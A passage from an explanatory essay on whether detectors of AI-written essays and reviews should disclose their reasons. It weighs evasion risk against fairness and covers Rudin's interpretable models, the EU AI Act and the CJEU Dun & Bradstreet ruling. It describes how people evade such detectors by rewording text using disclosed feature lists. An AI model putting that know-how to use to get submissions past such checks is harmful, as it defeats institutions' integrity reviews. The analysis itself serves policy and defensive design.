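People disagree about the right ratio. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English judge, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that standard, the university should name its reasons under the original assumptions, but not if 2,000 essays are machine-written. A university might accept a lower ratio if the penalty is rewriting the essay than if it is expulsion.

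The assumed rise in evasion is roughly in line with Dugan and colleagues' results for general text, where one rewrite with the feature list evaded their converted detector 25.5 percentage points more often than a plain rewrite. The gain over general rules about AI writing, which anyone can find, was only 13.5 points. If cheats would use those rules anyway, the essay example would have about 68 more missed cases and a break-even ratio of 1.8. (These rates come from an attack on every text. Many students who submit machine-written essays may not bother to reword them.)

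There is much less evidence for the assumed success of appeals. Researchers have measured evasion many times, but studies of whether named features help innocent people clear themselves are hard to find. Giving reasons might also help guilty students win appeals. If 10% of the 350 cheats caught by the more open system won their appeals, and none of those caught by the other system did, missed cases would rise by 135 instead of 100 and the ratio would be 3.6.

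### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin disputes the assumption behind this calculation, that understandable reasons mean worse performance. She argues that in high-stakes decisions they usually don't, and that operators should avoid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs about as well.

Rudin's argument about accuracy concerns data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. The three published rules that matched COMPAS are an example.

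Rudin also argues that black boxes hide mistakes. A typing error in one of COMPAS's many inputs could go unnoticed and affect whether someone goes free. With a short rule, a defendant can check every input and redo the calculation.

Rudin therefore suggests a rule for regulators that would bar black boxes from high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so that buyers could see how much accuracy they gain from the black box.

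Rudin argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed. A good credit score should measure creditworthiness, so that people who try to raise their scores end up more creditworthy. If openness lets people raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy, the operator learns that the score's features are poor.

The strongest reply is that neither part of this argument holds for detecting AI authorship. On general text, surface measures have caught far fewer AI texts than neural networks have, so choosing an understandable model of that kind means a real loss of accuracy. And because rewording an essay doesn't change who wrote it, better design can't make gaming harmless, though it might for credit scoring.

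Dugan and colleagues agree with Rudin that it is unreasonable to base major decisions on a detector that can't provide a rationale. Their own detectors provide reasons but aren't as transparent as Rudin asks, since an accused student can't redo the calculation by hand.

Rewording may defeat every model that people can check, so that only an opaque model can detect a kind of misconduct. Someone who agrees with Rudin could also argue that, in this case, perhaps a classifier's verdict should never justify a serious penalty. This seems right where human review can't confirm the verdict. It is less convincing for scam filters, because holding back a suspicious email does little harm and a person can read the message to see whether it is a scam.

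### Transparency and robustness in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main requirements on *high-risk* systems, which must be both open and resistant to evasion. Annex III of the Act lists many of these systems by use. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. The areas affected include education, employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review.

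One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, and it covered quality management.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent throughout their lifetime, and to withstand outsiders who try to change their results by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures must address inputs designed to cause a mistake ("model evasion"). The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is. The article sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum rate of evasion, so it gives providers little guidance on how much paraphrase a text classifier should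 withstand.

The transparency requirements for these systems are mainly about informing the organisations that use them. A recital to the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, describes them as "transparency and the provision of information to deployers". A university that buys an essay scorer would receive this information, but receiving it doesn't oblige the university to publish the features.

Article 86 gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation could probably satisfy this by naming the features that influenced the decision without giving their weights,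 which leaves some room to meet both duties at once.

It is less clear when this right begins. Its original start date was also 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and it is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those don't apply until December 2027.

### Which text classifiers count as high-risk

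The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat systems that propose grades for tests and exams as high-risk. They exclude programs that only average grades a teacher has already given and language apps that give learners feedback without affecting a qualification.

Systems that monitor students for cheating during tests are also high-risk. However, the draft excludes checks of submitted essays for plagiarism or improper collaboration from this category, because nobody monitors students while they write the essays. The passage doesn't mention AI authorship, but the same reasoning seems to exclude a detector that a university runs on finished essays. The detector might still fall under a different entry, for systems that evaluate learning outcomes, if its output affected the grade.

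An employer that used the same detector to filter job applications would find it harder to avoid the high-risk category, because Annex III lists that use. The same program could place heavy legal duties on an employer and few on a university, although a wrongful flag might harm a student as much as an applicant. Annex III does not list peer review among its education or employment uses.

The entry on credit scoring makes an exception for fraud detection, and DLA Piper (2026) asks how far that exception goes. A bank that uses the same data to score customers and look for fraud might have to explain the credit score but not the fraud result.

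### What an explanation has to contain

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good.

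According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

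This last suggestion can make a text classifier easier to evade. Suppose the credit agency tells a customer that an income €200 higher would have led to approval. Raising their income is hard, and a lender would welcome it if they did. The operator of a detector of AI-written reviews might tell a reviewer that the review would have passed without the word "thorough". This wouldn't change the decision already made, but the reviewer could easily leave the word out next time. The Court presents this kind of information as one option, so an operator worried about evasion could explain the decision in another way.

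The operator of an embedding classifier can say that a network turned a student's essay into 768 numbers and weighted them, but this tells the student little about how the essay was used. The operator could add an explanation from a method such as LIME, but it may not describe the procedure the classifier actually applied. Named features make the requirement to explain a result easier to meet, as long as their descriptions are accurate.

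The right concerns only automated decisions, so the ruling doesn't cover every flag. An operator might argue that its classifier only advises a person who decides. But under an earlier judgment, described in Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. By analogy, a misconduct panel that almost always followed the detector might not count as meaningful human review, but the judgment concerned credit, and courts could treat a university differently.

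Article 86 of the AI Act could partly fill this gap because it covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. AlgoSoc is sceptical that it will add much in practice, because it applies only to high-risk systems and only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively. A list of features that doesn't show how they affected the decision might not meet that standard.

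### Sharing reasons without publishing them

The Court also ruled that a company can't simply refuse to give an explanation because it would reveal a trade secret, and that national law can't let companies refuse as a rule. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure.

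The ruling concerns trade secrets and other people's data, not evasion. But a company that keeps its feature list secret to prevent evasion may well regard the list as a trade secret, and the same procedure would then apply. The judge or official could check whether the features justified the decision without making the list public. This protects the list well, but it is slow and expensive for a dispute over one essay.

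A simpler arrangement is to give reasons only to the person affected, after the decision. Someone who hasn't been flagged then has no list of reasons to work from. In the essay example, if this kept evasion to 15%, naming the reasons would be worthwhile even if a wrongful flag were slightly less serious than a missed case.

How long the arrangement would last depends on how many people receive reasons. At the original 10% evasion rate, the university would flag 450 machine-written essays and 95 honest ones, so 545 students could compare the reasons they were given after a single round. If the detector had only a few dozen influential features, they would not stay secret for long. The university could slow the leak by giving reasons only to students who appeal, or by naming only the few features that mattered most in each case. The risk is lower for a small fraud office that explains a handful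 of refusals a year.

Operators can also open the whole system to an auditor, who can compare error rates across groups and look for features that shouldn't count. Individual explanations can't protect people in these ways. Dugan and colleagues examined their detector that used an ordinary network and a ready-made autoencoder, and found that its strongest features on general text included HTML attributes and standard software licence wording, which indicate where a text came from rather than who wrote it. A student flagged because of one such feature would probably not realise that the whole detector had this problem.

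Auditors may disagree about which features to remove. Kantamneni and colleagues, whom Dugan and colleagues cite, recommended dropping all features based on formatting. Dugan and colleagues reply that a formatting habit that reliably separates AI text from human text may be legitimate evidence, and would let the provider decide case by case. An outside auditor seems better placed to decide, since the provider has an interest in keeping whatever raises its accuracy figures. But an audit doesn't tell an accused reviewer what counted against them, so it can't replace an individual explanation.

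The British records offer a version for the general public. Under the guidance, a department that can't publish some details should leave those fields out and briefly say why. If it can't publish anything, the guidance strongly recommends that it complete the record anyway and keep it internally. Officials can then check the internal record later, though outsiders have to trust that they do.

An operator could also use two classifiers for different purposes. A secret one would choose which texts a person examines, and the operator would impose a penalty only for reasons it could share with the accused. Those reasons wouldn't reveal how the secret classifier works. But the operator would have to drop any case the examiner couldn't substantiate. This may be rare for scams, because the examiner can read the request for money, but it could be common for machine-written essays unless the student's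 drafts or answers to questions provide evidence that the text alone doesn't.
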